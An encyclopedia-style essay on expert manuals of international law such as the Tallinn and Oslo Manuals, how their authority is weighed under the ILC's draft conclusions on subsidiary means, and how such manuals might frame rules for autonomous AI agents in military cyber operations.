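# Expert manuals of international law and rules of conduct for autonomous AI agents

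## What expert manuals are, and what "rules for AI agents" could mean

An expert manual of international law is a non-binding text in which a group of experts, usually lawyers and military specialists acting in a personal capacity, states the existing law on a subject as numbered rules with commentary. Such manuals cover war at sea, in the air, in cyberspace and in outer space, and government lawyers use them although no state has signed them. It is an open question whether the same method could establish what AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out many-step tasks without a person approving each step, may do in armed conflict and in cyberspace. The question is pressing because armed forces are adopting AI faster than states are writing law for it. Buchan (2026) describes AI as becoming a central feature of modern warfare, citing the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. Yet Dinstein and Dahl (2020),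 in *Oslo Manual on Select Topics of the Law of Armed Conflict*, found no specific reference to autonomous attack technology in international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. In January 2025 a team under the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, began drafting the *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*.

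### Where international law comes from

No legislature makes international law. The usual list of its sources is Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations, which decides disputes between states. The judges must apply treaties, custom and general principles of law. Article 38 also lists judicial decisions and the teachings of the most highly qualified scholars as "subsidiary means", which help to determine what the law is but don't create it. An expert manual belongs among the teachings, if it belongs anywhere on the list, and some manuals carry much more weight than others.

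A treaty binds only the states that join it. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of victims of war, obliges its parties to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. In their rule on weapons reviews, Dinstein and Dahl therefore write that a party to the Protocol "must" review an autonomous weapon when developing or buying it, while a state outside the Protocol "should" do so when buying one. General principles are broad ideas common to national legal systems, such as good faith.

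Custom takes more work to find, because it is unwritten. The UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018) sets out the method in sixteen conclusions drawn up by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. There must be a general practice, which means that states' behaviour in line with the supposed rule is widespread, representative and consistent. The practice need not have lasted for any minimum period. Military operations, diplomatic letters, statutes and court judgments can all count as practice, as can inaction in some circumstances. States must also accept the practice as law (*opinio juris*), which means that they follow it from a sense of legal right or obligation and not merely from habit.

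Anyone who asserts a customary rule has to show both elements, each with its own evidence. A practice that states don't accept as law is only a usage. The United Nations' *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) describes a belief about the law with no practice behind it as "mere aspiration". It cites the *Asylum* case, in which the International Court of Justice had to decide whether a state that shelters a fugitive in its embassy may unilaterally classify the fugitive's offence in a way that binds the other state. The court rejected the alleged rule because it found so much contradiction in what states had done and said, and so much political expediency, that it could discern no uniform usage accepted as law. A customary rule binds all states except one that objected while the rule was forming and has kept objecting.

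Only the practice of states, and in certain cases of international organisations, counts towards customary international law. A software company does not create custom by forbidding its agents to touch hospital networks, however many customers it has, and neither does a group of professors by writing that such a rule exists. Their conduct may be relevant in assessing state practice, but it cannot replace it.

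This creates a difficulty for any manual on a new technology. Schmitt concedes in *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* that states keep most of their cyber practice secret and rarely say in public what they think the law requires, which makes custom specific to cyber operations hard to identify. The experts on that project instead started from general rules that already bound states and asked how each one applied to cyber operations. The International Law Commission accepts some deduction from broad customary rules to narrower ones, if lawyers use it cautiously. A manual on AI agents would also have to rely on such deduction, probably more heavily.

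### Restating the law and proposing it

Deducing a rule from existing law can turn into inventing one, which is why lawyers separate the law as it is (*lex lata*) from the law as someone would like it to be (*lex ferenda*). The statute of the International Law Commission draws a version of this distinction, "for convenience", between codification and progressive development. The Commission's *About the Commission* describes codification as formulating rules more precisely in fields that already have extensive state practice, and progressive development as preparing draft treaties on subjects that states have not yet regulated, or where their practice is still thin.

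Manual writers nearly always claim to be doing something like codification. The Institute of International Law assured governments in the preface to *The Laws of War on Land* (the Oxford Manual of 1880) that it had not sought innovations and had only put accepted ideas into clear form. Schmitt calls *Tallinn Manual 2.0* an objective restatement and denies that it is a guide to best practice or a contribution to progressive development. Dinstein and Dahl also disclaim innovation, "however desirable this may appear to be".

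Pues and Geiß (2021), in *International manuals in international humanitarian law*, doubt that anyone can separate restating existing law from proposing new law. Drawing on the legal scholar Wouter Werner, they argue that repeating a rule in a new setting changes it, because the drafters choose which rules to recall and which aspects to stress, and because old words take on new meaning when applied to things their original drafters never considered. They suspect that manuals are still called restatements partly as marketing, since states welcome a restatement but resist a private group that announces new law. Pues and Geiß object to proposals presented as existing law, not to experts openly proposing rules.

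The complaint has more force against some rules than others. Applying the ban on attacking civilians to autonomous weapons is a short step, because the ban never depended on the type of weapon. Requiring a person to supervise every autonomous weapon would be a much longer one. The Oslo Manual finds no specific requirement of that kind in existing law, although it accepts that a human supervisor may be what makes a particular system lawful to use. Someone who thinks supervision should be compulsory can still argue for it as new law.

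### What a manual looks like

The short numbered text in a manual is the black-letter rule. Rule 41 of the Oslo Manual is a typical one-sentence example. It states, in paraphrase, that attacks using remotely piloted, highly automated or autonomous systems, or swarms, are subject to international humanitarian law, in particular distinction, proportionality and the duty to take feasible precautions. Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions are the practicable steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as checking what a target is.

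That sentence settles little by itself, and most of the guidance is in the nine numbered paragraphs of commentary. The drafters explain there that these weapons are not unlawful in themselves. They suggest that a fairly simple machine might comply if its user confines it to a time and place where everyone present is certainly a lawful target. Elsewhere, a system working without human judgment would need to determine whether the target is lawful and whether attacking it would be lawful in the circumstances of that moment. The drafters also warn against giving a human supervisor so many machines that the supervision becomes nominal.

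A manual's rules and commentary do not always carry the same authority. The fifteen Oslo experts adopted the rules by consensus, but a small drafting committee took sole responsibility for the commentary because it was impracticable for the whole group to approve it line by line. In *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, the commentary also records dissent. Schmitt explains that it gives each rule's legal basis and practical implications, then reports majority and minority opinions, questions on which the experts split evenly, positions that only a few experts held, and some state views that none of the experts shared. A reader who quotes only the black-letter rule can therefore miss a serious dispute about what it means.

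Manuals differ greatly in size. The first *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare*, which Schmitt directed, has 95 rules, and its successor, *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, has 154. The main manuals are these:

| Manual | Year | Subject | Convener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Manual | 1880 | War on land | Institute of International Law |
| San Remo Manual | 1994 | Naval warfare | International Institute of Humanitarian Law |
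| Air and Missile Warfare Manual | 2009; commentary 2010 | Air and missile warfare | Program on Humanitarian Policy and Conflict Research, Harvard University |
| Tallinn Manual | 2013 | Cyber warfare | NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence |
| Tallinn Manual 2.0 | 2017 | Cyber operations in war and peace | NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence |
| Leuven Manual | 2017 | Peace operations | International Society for Military Law and the Law of War |
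| Oslo Manual | 2020 | Selected topics, including autonomous weapons | Norwegian Ministry of Defence, which funded it and appointed its directors |
| Newport Manual | 2023 | Naval warfare | Stockton Center for International Law, US Naval War College |
| McGill manual (MILAMOS) | In drafting by 2021 | Military uses of outer space | McGill University |
| Woomera Manual | 2024 | Military space operations | Universities of Adelaide, Exeter, Nebraska and New South Wales |
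| Lieber Manual | In drafting since 2025 | AI in warfare | Lieber Institute, West Point |

The gap of more than a century near the top of the table is partly due to selection, since the table leaves out a naval manual that the Institute of International Law adopted in 1913. Still, most of the activity is recent. Pues and Geiß connect it with stalled treaty-making at a time of rapid technical change, and note that newer projects, including *Tallinn Manual 2.0* and the space manuals, have moved beyond the laws of war into peacetime law. Emily Crawford, a legal scholar writing in the Lieber Institute's *Non-Binding Norms in the Law of Armed Conflict*, adds that a few dozen experts can finish a text sooner than 196 states can, and without diluting it through bargaining at a diplomatic conference. The drawback, she says, is that a small group may represent few legal traditions and regions. Only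 states, not expert groups, can make international law, as Schmitt tells an audience of military lawyers in *Law Formation and Development*.

### What an AI agent is

From here on, "AI agent" means an AI system that pursues a goal through several steps and acts on other systems without human approval of each step. Suppose an army's cyber unit uses one to protect the computer network that handles the army's supplies. An officer gives it a single instruction, to stop an intrusion that began that morning. The agent reads the server logs, finds that the intruder is using a stolen password, cancels the password, and traces the traffic to a rented server in another country. It could then block that server's traffic at the army's own gateway, or break into the server and erase it, along with any other data stored there. It would take either step without anyone approving it beforehand. A chatbot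 that listed the same options and left the officer to act on them would not be an agent.

The older term "autonomous weapon" covers a different set of machines. A US Department of Defense directive, which the Oslo experts cite, uses it for weapons that, once switched on, choose and attack their own targets without needing further action by an operator. A weapon that follows a fixed program, without planning toward a goal, could meet that definition. The Oslo Manual defines the term more narrowly. Under its definition, an autonomous weapon must apply "human-like reasoning" to decide whether, how and when to attack, and in 2020 its experts knew of no such system. The agent on the supply network may never fire at anything, so a manual about weapons alone would leave out much of what agents do.

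### Three addressees

Suppose someone proposes the rule "do not damage computers that civilians depend on" for this case. Before asking whether the rule is good law, one has to know its addressee, which is the person, body or system that has to act on it.

The addressee might be the state. International lawyers will find this reading the most natural, and Schmitt wrote mainly for state legal advisers. The rule then treats the agent like any other equipment. If the agent erases the foreign server, lawyers ask whether the operation counts as an act of the state (attribution) and whether it broke an obligation that the state owed. Rule 43 of the Oslo Manual takes this form for autonomous weapons. It makes states responsible for wrongful operations attributable to them, including the actions of everyone in their armed forces. Such a rule can clearly establish who is responsible for the damage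 without helping an engineer prevent it.

The rules might instead apply to the people who build or deploy the agent. The officer chose to switch it on, a commander decided how far it could go, and programmers, perhaps at a private company, determined what it would do when unsure. Dinstein and Dahl's Rule 44 makes everyone involved in an operation responsible for their own role, in proportion to their involvement. For remotely piloted aircraft, the commentary lists people ranging from the operator and the mission planners to those who prepared the software and those who gave legal advice. The Oslo experts admit, however, that it is not clear exactly where criminal responsibility will lie for particular acts of an autonomous weapon. Companies raise a further problem, since much of the law that governs what they build and sell is national law, which *Tallinn Manual 2.0* does not cover.

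Or the rule might be an instruction for the agent itself to follow while it works. The Oslo experts are firm that international humanitarian law imposes obligations on persons, not on weapons, so the agent cannot owe a legal duty to spare the civilian server. People can still write instructions for it so that they and their state meet their own duties, but those instructions will have to be quite different from Rule 41, because "take feasible precautions" assumes a reader who knows what is feasible. People might instead tell the agent to identify who else uses an outside machine before altering it, and to stop and ask the officer if it cannot find out.

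Instructions of this last kind need not match the law closely. An army could forbid its agents from ever leaving its own network, even though the law would sometimes allow its officers to act abroad. Breaking that prohibition would not in itself put the state in breach of international law, but an agent that followed every instruction could still cause a breach if the instructions were wrong.

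## What gives a manual legal weight

An expert manual is not binding, so it influences a legal decision only as far as the decision-makers trust it. How far they should trust it is partly a legal question. The Statute of the International Court of Justice gives scholars' writings a modest role in the judges' reasoning, and the International Law Commission has drafted criteria for weighing a particular text.

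### Finding law without making it

Article 38(1)(d) of the Statute requires the judges to apply judicial decisions and "the teachings of the most highly qualified publicists of the various ...". "Publicists" is an old term for scholars of international law. The clause describes both as "subsidiary means for the determination of rules of law". In *Third report on subsidiary means for the determination of rules*, Jalloh (2025) describes these means as subordinate to the three sources of law listed before them and says their main function is to assist those sources. As the Commission's Special Rapporteur on the topic, Charles Chernor Jalloh prepares its reports and proposes its text.

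In the earlier example, an army's AI agent erases a rented server abroad. Suppose the country where the server stands complains that the army violated its sovereignty, and quotes a numbered rule from a manual. The army's lawyers can answer that no state signed the manual. The country must then point to a treaty, or to state practice accepted as law. If the manual's commentary contains such evidence, it saves the country's lawyers a great deal of work and may persuade a judge who would never have assembled the evidence alone. If the commentary cites only other scholars, the rule has little legal support, and citing more scholars who agree will not help much.

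The clause covers both judgments and teachings, but a judgment of the Court also binds the parties to the case. Jalloh allows for this, noting that some subsidiary means may have further functions and serve as an independent basis for rights and obligations. A manual has no such effect, but if an army copies a manual's rules into its orders, soldiers must obey them because the army issued the orders.

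### The Commission's draft

Article 38 offers only the words "most highly qualified" and "of the various nations" as guidance on how much weight a text deserves. The International Law Commission's *Subsidiary means for the determination of rules of international law* (2025) tries to give fuller guidance in thirteen draft conclusions. They cover court decisions, teachings, and "any other means generally used" to help determine the law. The draft places the works of expert bodies and the resolutions of international organisations in this last category.

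The text is still a draft. The International Law Commission's Drafting Committee, which settles wording, finished it in May 2025, but the full Commission only took note of it that year. The Commission attributes the delay to a shortened session, which left no time to translate and consider the commentaries. According to its *Daily Bulletin* (2026), the Commission adopted the thirteen conclusions on first reading on 27 April 2026 and worked through the commentaries from 21 to 23 July.

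Governments now have until 1 December 2027 to send written comments, according to the International Law Commission's *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)* (2026). The Commission's 2027 session ends in July, four months before that deadline, so a second reading, at which members revise the text in light of the comments, is unlikely before 2028. Jalloh had expected it in 2027. The Commission also faces an election in 2027, so some of the members who finish the text may not have helped write it.

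States have already had some influence on the draft, though the visible effects on its text are small so far. For example, the drafters moved the conclusion on the nature of subsidiary means nearer the front after hearing from states. Jalloh lists six governments that sent information about their practice in 2023 and 2024: the Netherlands, Sierra Leone, the United States, Ireland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Delegates discussed the draft in the Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's legal committee, in autumn 2025. The Sixth Committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026) lists a further debate on the Commission's 2025 and 2026 reports together, which opened on 26 October 2026.

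The Commission is an expert body, so its criteria apply to its own draft. The Commission does well on some of them because the General Assembly created it, assigned its task and elects its members. How well states receive the draft will be clearer once they have submitted their written comments.

### Six criteria for any subsidiary means

Draft conclusion 4 lists six factors for weighing any subsidiary means. It does not rank them or set a minimum score. The words "inter alia" leave the list open, so a critic could raise another factor, such as who paid for the work.

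Representativeness, the first item on the list, concerns whether the people behind a text come from a wide enough range of backgrounds. For teachings, draft conclusion 8 gives special standing to those that reflect "coinciding views" among competent people from different legal systems and regions, and adds gender and linguistic diversity as considerations. A manual's conveners can make it more representative by inviting people before the outline is fixed, paying for travel and interpretation, and searching for state practice in languages other than English. These steps would achieve much more than adding a few contributors from distant regions once the draft is finished.

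The quality of a manual's reasoning depends on whether readers can trace each rule to its evidence. A convener can require the experts to cite the treaty article or state practice behind each rule in the commentary, and to say where they deduced a narrow rule from a broad one. A manual on AI agents would probably contain many rules deduced this way.

A manual requires technical as well as legal expertise. If the participants misunderstand how an agent obtains access to a server, they may reach the wrong legal answer even when their legal reasoning is sound. Publishing each participant's qualifications and the chapters they worked on lets readers judge whether qualified people handled each question.

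The level of agreement behind a rule is hard to judge, because a group that insists on consensus can always reach it by making the rule vaguer. Everyone can endorse "take feasible precautions" while disagreeing about every actual case. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* reports divisions in its commentary. Doing this may make a manual look weaker as a whole, but it lets readers see which statements the entire group supports.

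Reception by states and other entities mostly comes after publication, when governments cite a manual, ignore it or reject parts of it. The convener can ask governments for comments beforehand but cannot make them approve the manual. The last item, a mandate, is a task that someone has formally given the body, and the draft includes it only "where applicable". A group that a university assembles has no mandate from states, even if a defence ministry funds it.

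### Teachings or the work of an expert body

Which draft conclusions apply to a manual depends partly on whether it counts as teachings or as the work of an expert body. Draft conclusion 9, on teachings, refers back to the six general criteria, "as appropriate", while draft conclusion 11, on expert bodies, adds five more.

The thirteen conclusions do not mention manuals, but draft conclusion 10 covers works by "bodies consisting of experts serving in their personal capacity", which is close to how manual groups describe themselves. Oyarzábal (2025), who chaired the Drafting Committee, explains the wording in *Subsidiary means for the determination of rules of international law*. The committee chose "works" partly because the word could include texts prepared by academic institutions. The bodies it had in mind included notable academic institutions and the Institute of International Law, which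 wrote the Oxford Manual of 1880. It preferred "bodies" to "groups" because "groups" has a particular meaning at the United Nations. That is no reason to exclude a team that meets for one project and then disbands, so most manuals fit the expert-body category better.

There is also a case for classing manuals as teachings. Jalloh's original plan discussed the output of private expert groups in the chapter on teachings, and a manual is in substance a book that scholars and practitioners have written together. The classification could affect a manual's standing, because the draft says that teachings "are" a subsidiary means, whereas the works of expert bodies "may serve" as one. According to Oyarzábal, the drafters chose the weaker verb because Article 38(1)(d) expressly names teachings but not expert bodies. The International Law Commission's *Provisional summary record of the 3728th meeting*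 (2025) shows that some members warned against turning Article 38(1)(d) into a "catch-all provision". A state that disliked a manual could use that warning to argue that it is only teachings.

The members also disagreed about whether to separate private bodies from public ones. Jalloh had proposed one conclusion for private groups and another for bodies that states create or empower, such as the UN committees that monitor human rights treaties. He still recommended separate provisions after the plenary debate in May 2025. Other members thought the line would be difficult to draw in practice. Oyarzábal describes the International Committee of the Red Cross as hybrid, for example, and members could not agree whether its output counted as teachings or as the work of an expert body. An earlier Commission project had dealt separately with expert treaty bodies because states had given them the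 task of interpreting the relevant treaty, but the drafters saw no similar reason here. They put all expert bodies into one conclusion and left the differences to the commentary, which was also to explain the words "may serve".

The merger helps manuals in principle, because it puts a university project in the same category as a UN committee and lets the two compete on the quality of their work. But the difference between public and private bodies still matters under the criteria, since a UN committee can point to a mandate and a formal selection procedure. A convener need not decide whether a manual is the work of an expert body or teachings, because meeting the five additional criteria for expert bodies will also strengthen the text if a court treats it as teachings.

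### Five more criteria for expert bodies

Draft conclusion 11 begins with the "character and normative value" of the work. Texts from the same body can serve different purposes. Oyarzábal gives the example of a human rights committee, which issues general comments on a treaty and also decides individual complaints. In a manual, the black-letter rules, the commentary and any recommendations differ in a similar way. Clear labels would stop readers from citing a recommendation as settled law.

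The next factor is methodology. The Drafting Committee first considered a more demanding phrase, "the care and objectivity" with which a body produces its works, but some members found that this would lead to subjective judgments and be hard to apply in a principled way. The committee also considered "sources relied upon" and "thoroughness of the work" before it chose "methodology" as neutral and flexible enough to cover various signs of reliability.

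This made it much easier to show that the criterion was met. A convener can publish the rules for drafting and voting, the sources the researchers searched, and how the group dealt with comments from states, whereas nobody can publish proof that the group was objective. The drawback is that a group with a strong shared bias can follow a careful method and document every step. Readers will have to look for that bias in the group's membership and selection, and in the evidence it left out.

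A work must also remain relevant despite "subsequent developments". Oyarzábal mentions decolonisation and globalisation, which took decades, as changes that may reduce the value of a text from the 1920s. A manual on AI agents could lose relevance much sooner, either because states begin to express their views or because its factual assumptions about the agents stop being true. Dating the evidence and committing to a revision would help. The committee rejected a similar test for teachings because it might discourage people from using old works that still have authority.

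Another criterion is the extent to which the body consists of experts "with competence in international law". The drafters wrote "the extent to which" instead of "whether" because some respected bodies have members who are not specialists in international law. In a group writing a manual on AI, each engineer who joins improves the group's technical expertise under conclusion 4 but reduces the proportion of international lawyers under conclusion 11. One solution is to have engineers advise on facts and test the draft rules while lawyers take responsibility for the legal statements.

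Finally, the "process and basis of selection" concerns who picked the experts and why. Oyarzábal links it to the legitimacy of the body and the scrutiny its members faced. For a private group, this probably means publishing the selection criteria, the names of those who chose, and the sources of funding. The drafters left out a separate requirement of independence because they considered it part of serving in a "personal capacity". That seems optimistic, since a military lawyer can take part in a personal capacity while still working for an office that has a position on the question.

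Another proposed criterion was "the extent to which the works seek to state existing law". Its supporters took the idea from the Commission's earlier work on custom and argued that nothing else on the list fully covered it. Some members replied that not every expert body tries to state existing law. The committee accepted that the point was relevant but moved it to the commentary. It had also considered a reference to existing law in the conclusion on teachings, but dropped it as too restrictive.

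This may be the most important omission for manuals, because nearly all of them claim to restate the law. The proposed words would have made that claim a separate item in the list, and a manual would have gained weight for trying to state existing law even if it failed. Courts would also have struggled to apply such a test if Pues and Geiß are right that restating a rule in a new setting changes it. Under "character and normative value", a judge can still consider whether a manual states existing law, and can check its reasoning rule by rule instead of relying on the preface.

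### When the criteria conflict

Suppose two groups write about whether an army's AI agent may alter a computer in a neutral country. The first is made up of twelve lawyers from three allied states, who have all advised on real cyber operations. They all agree that the agent may do so if the damage is slight. The second is made up of forty lawyers from thirty states, few of whom have seen such an operation, and they reject that view by 24 votes to 16. The first group has more expertise and is more united, but the second is more representative.

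Draft conclusion 4 has no formula for choosing between the two groups, so it is sensible to rely on each for what it is likely to know. The twelve are the better source on what happens in an operation and what an officer could realistically check beforehand. Their unanimity is weak evidence that states in general accept a rule, because lawyers from allied forces may share training and policy. The 24 to 16 split suggests that the law is unsettled, which may be the most useful finding in either text. Draft conclusion 8 strictly applies only to teachings, but its phrase "coinciding views" supports this approach, since agreement across legal systems is harder to reach and therefore more informative.

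Jalloh found that international courts, including the International Court of Justice, have drawn on the teachings of a remarkably small set of scholars, mostly Western men at elite institutions. *The ILC study on teachings as subsidiary means* (Zammit Borda, Mandelbaum and Pelliconi, 2026) takes up this finding and argues for a pluralist reading of the International Law Commission's work. It holds that the lack of diversity is systemic and affects the legitimacy of subsidiary means, because it privileges some voices in deciding what the law is and silences others.

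Diversity among a manual's experts is useful for getting the law right as well as for fairness. Custom depends on what states do and accept, and a scholar's nationality doesn't make a claim about it true or false, but it can affect which evidence the scholar finds and how they interpret it. A group that reads only English will miss statements in other languages, and one drawn from a few militaries may treat their habits as general practice. Adding members from elsewhere helps only if they can influence the text.

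### Who can interpret the law with authority

A more basic doubt is that perhaps only states, which make international law, can say authoritatively what it means. The parties to a treaty can agree on what its words mean, and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to take that agreement into account. Experts have no comparable power, so on this view even a manual that met all eleven criteria would remain an informed opinion, which a state could reject without giving reasons.

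This is nearly right about who can bind whom, except that states can give a court the power to decide a dispute and must then comply with its decision. No state has given any manual's expert group that power.

But experts can also have authority over interpretation in a weaker sense, where other people start from the experts' reading and feel they must explain any departure from it. Experts can acquire this authority without anyone's consent. A government lawyer who has until morning to advise on a cyber operation will open the manual that already has a numbered rule on the subject. If lawyers on the other side use the same manual, the two sides will argue about what the rule covers and may never ask whether the rule exists in law. This is more likely when states keep their own views secret, because the experts' version is then the only detailed one available.

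How much such influence should count depends largely on how one interprets states' silence. Someone who treats silence as acceptance will think that a widely used manual gradually becomes a guide to the law itself. Under the Commission's stricter 2018 conclusions on custom, a failure to react to a practice can be evidence of acceptance only if states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. A book by private experts is not a state practice, and its publication rarely obliges a government to respond. Frequent citation by lawyers therefore shows that a manual is useful, but it is much better evidence that a rule is law when a state publicly adopts it as its own legal view.

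## Choosing the experts and drafting the rules

A reader who applies the International Law Commission's criteria to a manual needs to know who chose its experts and how they worked. The two Tallinn Manuals are a good example because participants and critics have both described the process in detail. One account is by Michael Schmitt, who directed both projects and so has an interest in how readers judge the manuals.

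### Convening and paying

Both projects began with an invitation from the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a research and training centre in Tallinn, Estonia. According to the *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare*, the Centre stands outside NATO's command structure and takes no NATO funding. Eleven NATO countries sponsored the Centre when that edition came out. In September 2009 a small group met in Tallinn, decided that a manual on cyber warfare was worth writing, and drew up a provisional table of contents. The other experts joined later, when the project's scope was already set as war and the use of force, with very little on spying or cybercrime.

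Schmitt reports that the Centre hosted every session and never tried to influence the experts' conclusions. That may well be true, but whoever chooses the subject and the director has considerable influence before drafting starts. *Going for a test drive* (Lijnzaad, 2022) describes the drafters of expert manuals as mostly "self-appointed groups", with states largely absent.

The San Remo Manual on naval warfare had several funders. Arne Willy Dahl (2026), who worked on it and co-edited the Oslo Manual, recalls in the policy brief *International Military Manuals as Sources of Law* that employers paid many participants' expenses and the hosts found the rest where they could. For the 1991 meeting in Norway, the Norwegian Red Cross and the shipowners' association contributed, and a naval base provided services.

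When a project's money comes from scattered sources, no sponsor can easily dominate it, but the money can run out. This happened to a later San Remo manual, on armed conflicts that are not between states, after three expert meetings. A small committee finished it, and Dahl thinks it lacks the standing that approval by a large group would have given it. The Virginia-Georgetown Manual on the use of force also ran out of money, and its drafting committee completed the text with written comments from the experts. A convener who wants a broad group to adopt the final text therefore needs to have funding for the last meeting before inviting the experts.

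### Picking the experts

Manual groups have varied greatly in size. Most of the figures below are Dahl's.

| Manual | Experts | Others involved |
|---|---|---|
| San Remo (1994) | 57 participants, with a core of about a dozen | 95 associated experts and observers |
| Air and Missile Warfare (2009) | 37 | Governments, in a parallel consultation |
| Tallinn (2013) | 18 to 20 | 4 observers, plus peer reviewers |
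| Leuven (2017) | 29, including observers | |
| Tallinn 2.0 (2017) | 19 or 20 | More than 50 peer reviewers, plus observers |
| Oslo (2020) | 15 | A few governments, near the end |
| Newport (2023) | 9 authors | 8 peer reviewers, 2 observers |

Sources give different numbers of experts even for the same manual. Tanodomdej (2019), in *The Tallinn Manuals and the Making of the International Law*, puts the first Tallinn group at 19, while the abstract of the *Tallinn Manual* gives 20. For the second group, the publisher of *Tallinn Manual 2.0* gives 20, while NATO CCDCOE, the centre that convened it, gives 19. The numbers may differ because only some include the director.

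A small group works quickly. The nine Newport authors needed little more than two years, compared with about six for San Remo. In a group that small, everyone can also read every page. A larger group will know of more state practice and is less likely to share a blind spot. But a long list of names can overstate how many people were consistently involved. Most of the San Remo participants changed with the topic and the host, and about a dozen people provided the continuity. The second Tallinn project tried to get both advantages by letting about twenty experts decide and asking for comments from more than fifty outsiders, who could point out missing evidence but could not block a rule.

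Schmitt chose the members. Tanodomdej reports that the Centre gave him full discretion, and that neither Schmitt nor the manuals explain how he used it. The first edition's introduction describes only the kinds of people sought: practising lawyers who had worked on cyber issues, leading academics on the use of force and the law of war, and technical experts.

Seven of the 19 people in Tanodomdej's count for 2013 were American, including Schmitt. None came from Russia, China, Iran or Israel, all of which were reportedly involved in cyber operations. Critics called the group geographically biased and made a similar complaint about its evidence. The experts regularly consulted the military manuals of Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* defends this choice on the grounds that the four manuals are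 public and lawyers find them especially useful. It adds that the group included people who had helped to write each of them. As a result, the experts knew these four states' views far better than those of other states.

The conveners responded by widening the second group. In *The Tallinn Manual 2.0: Highlights and Insights*, Eric Talbot Jensen (2017), a member of both groups, attributes the change directly to the criticism. The newcomers included experts from Thailand, Japan, China and Belarus, and specialists in human rights, space law and telecommunications. Tanodomdej also lists an Israeli member, but notes that most of the group was still Western. In *Lieber Studies Making and Shaping LOAC Volume*, a Lieber Institute essay on the influence of manuals ("LOAC" is the law of armed conflict), Schmitt defends the membership, arguing that the experts' varied backgrounds and the worldwide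 peer review created a true "marketplace of ideas".

Another common defence is that all the experts took part in a personal capacity. This answers the charge that they were speaking for their governments, but a lawyer who takes no instructions can still know one country's practice much better than another's. The wider membership also affected only part of the book. Schmitt explains that the second group replaced the first nine of the original 95 rules, while members of the first group approved the changes to the others and added one new rule. The original group therefore produced 87 of the second edition's 154 rules, including all those on armed conflict, so the experts from China, Thailand and Belarus had no vote on what counts as an attack.

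### Engineers and observers

Lawyers are better placed than engineers to judge whether a custom exists, but without technical advice they can easily write rules for operations that nobody could carry out, or miss the ones that people carry out every day. The first Tallinn project included technical experts in the discussions to prevent this. The McGill project on military uses of space gave them a more clearly limited role. Jakhu and Freeland (2022), in *McGill Manual on International Law Applicable to Military Uses of Outer Space*, distinguish core legal experts from the scientists who supported them. According to McGill University's *Manual on International Law Applicable to Military Uses of Outer Space* (2021), a description of the project, the lead technical expert also sat on the editorial committee. This division of roles works only if the engineers see the drafts early enough to change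 them.

NATO's Allied Command Transformation, US Cyber Command and the International Committee of the Red Cross sent observers to the first Tallinn project. The observers took full part in the discussion and drafting, but the experts could adopt a rule without their consent. A vote would have tied the organisations to the text, and some would probably have stayed away. As observers, they contributed practical knowledge and could still disagree with the text in public.

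Two of the three represented armed forces within one alliance, which made the range of views narrower than it had to be. The Leuven Manual on peace operations had observers from the UN's peacekeeping department, the African Union and the Red Cross, as ISMLLW's *Composition of the Group of Experts & Observers* (2019) records. (ISMLLW is the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War.)

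### From a first draft to an agreed rule

For the first Tallinn Manual, every expert researched some topics and proposed rules with an outline of the commentary. Three teams then refined the combined draft and brought it to the full group, which held eight three-day meetings between 2010 and 2012. Some passages went back to the teams for more work. An editorial committee met twelve times to check the commentary, and outside specialists reviewed it. In July 2012 the whole group approved the rules and the commentary, whereas the Oslo experts left the commentary to a small committee.

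The second edition covered too many subjects for that method, so specialists wrote the first drafts. The editors sent these to peer reviewers before the group discussed them in three week-long sessions. This must have saved a lot of time. It also meant, for example, that a human rights expert who doubted a draft on space law had to argue against a text that several specialists had already approved.

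Under both procedures, every expert had to agree to a rule. The *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* acknowledges that some members wanted stricter or looser standards, and that the rules contain the wording everyone could accept. Where treaties and state practice offered little guidance, the experts deliberately wrote broad rules, because they agreed that a principle applied in cyberspace but not on how far it applied.

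Majority voting would have produced more precise rules. But a government has little reason to care that eleven experts outvoted eight, and the eight might have published their own version. Experts can also leave a rule out and say why. The McGill experts agreed on 52 rules but could not agree about protecting the environment, interfering with satellite navigation, or "laser dazzling", which means temporarily blinding a satellite's sensor with a laser. Jakhu and Freeland leave those three subjects to a separate discussion in the volume of commentaries. Such a discussion is less useful than a rule to a lawyer who needs one, but it is hard to mistake for settled law.

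The Tallinn commentary uses set phrases to indicate how many experts held a view. Jensen explains that "some of the Experts" usually means several people or a small minority, while "a few" normally means one person, or sometimes two. If the experts "acknowledged a view", none of them held it. In one of his examples, all the experts agreed in a rule that a state may make laws governing what its nationals do online while abroad. But according to the commentary on a later rule, a few of them thought that the state's authority over the data its nationals create there is often a different matter.

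The manual doesn't name the people who held each view, which makes it easier for government lawyers to speak freely. But readers can't tell whether a lone dissenter was the group's only specialist on the subject or its only member from outside NATO.

Schmitt thinks the manuals became influential partly because their drafters chose to record every reasonable view. States seldom felt constrained, because they could usually find support for their position somewhere in the commentary. This makes governments more willing to use a manual, but it also lets them choose the reading that suits them and cite a respected source for it. Officers may want something simpler. When Dahl asked whether the Air and Missile Warfare Manual had helped during the 2011 Libya campaign, an officer who had served at the air operations centre called it "our bible".

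### What counts as an attack

The word "attack" is a good test of the method, because so much of international humanitarian law depends on it. In the law of armed conflict, the ban on targeting civilians and the rule of proportionality apply mainly to attacks in a narrower sense than the everyday one, which covers any hostile hack. An operation that doesn't qualify as an attack is not subject to those rules, although armed forces must still take care to spare civilians. (An "armed attack", which entitles a state to defend itself, is a separate concept.) All the experts in the first group agreed that cyber attacks on civilians and civilian objects are unlawful, but they disagreed about which operations are attacks.

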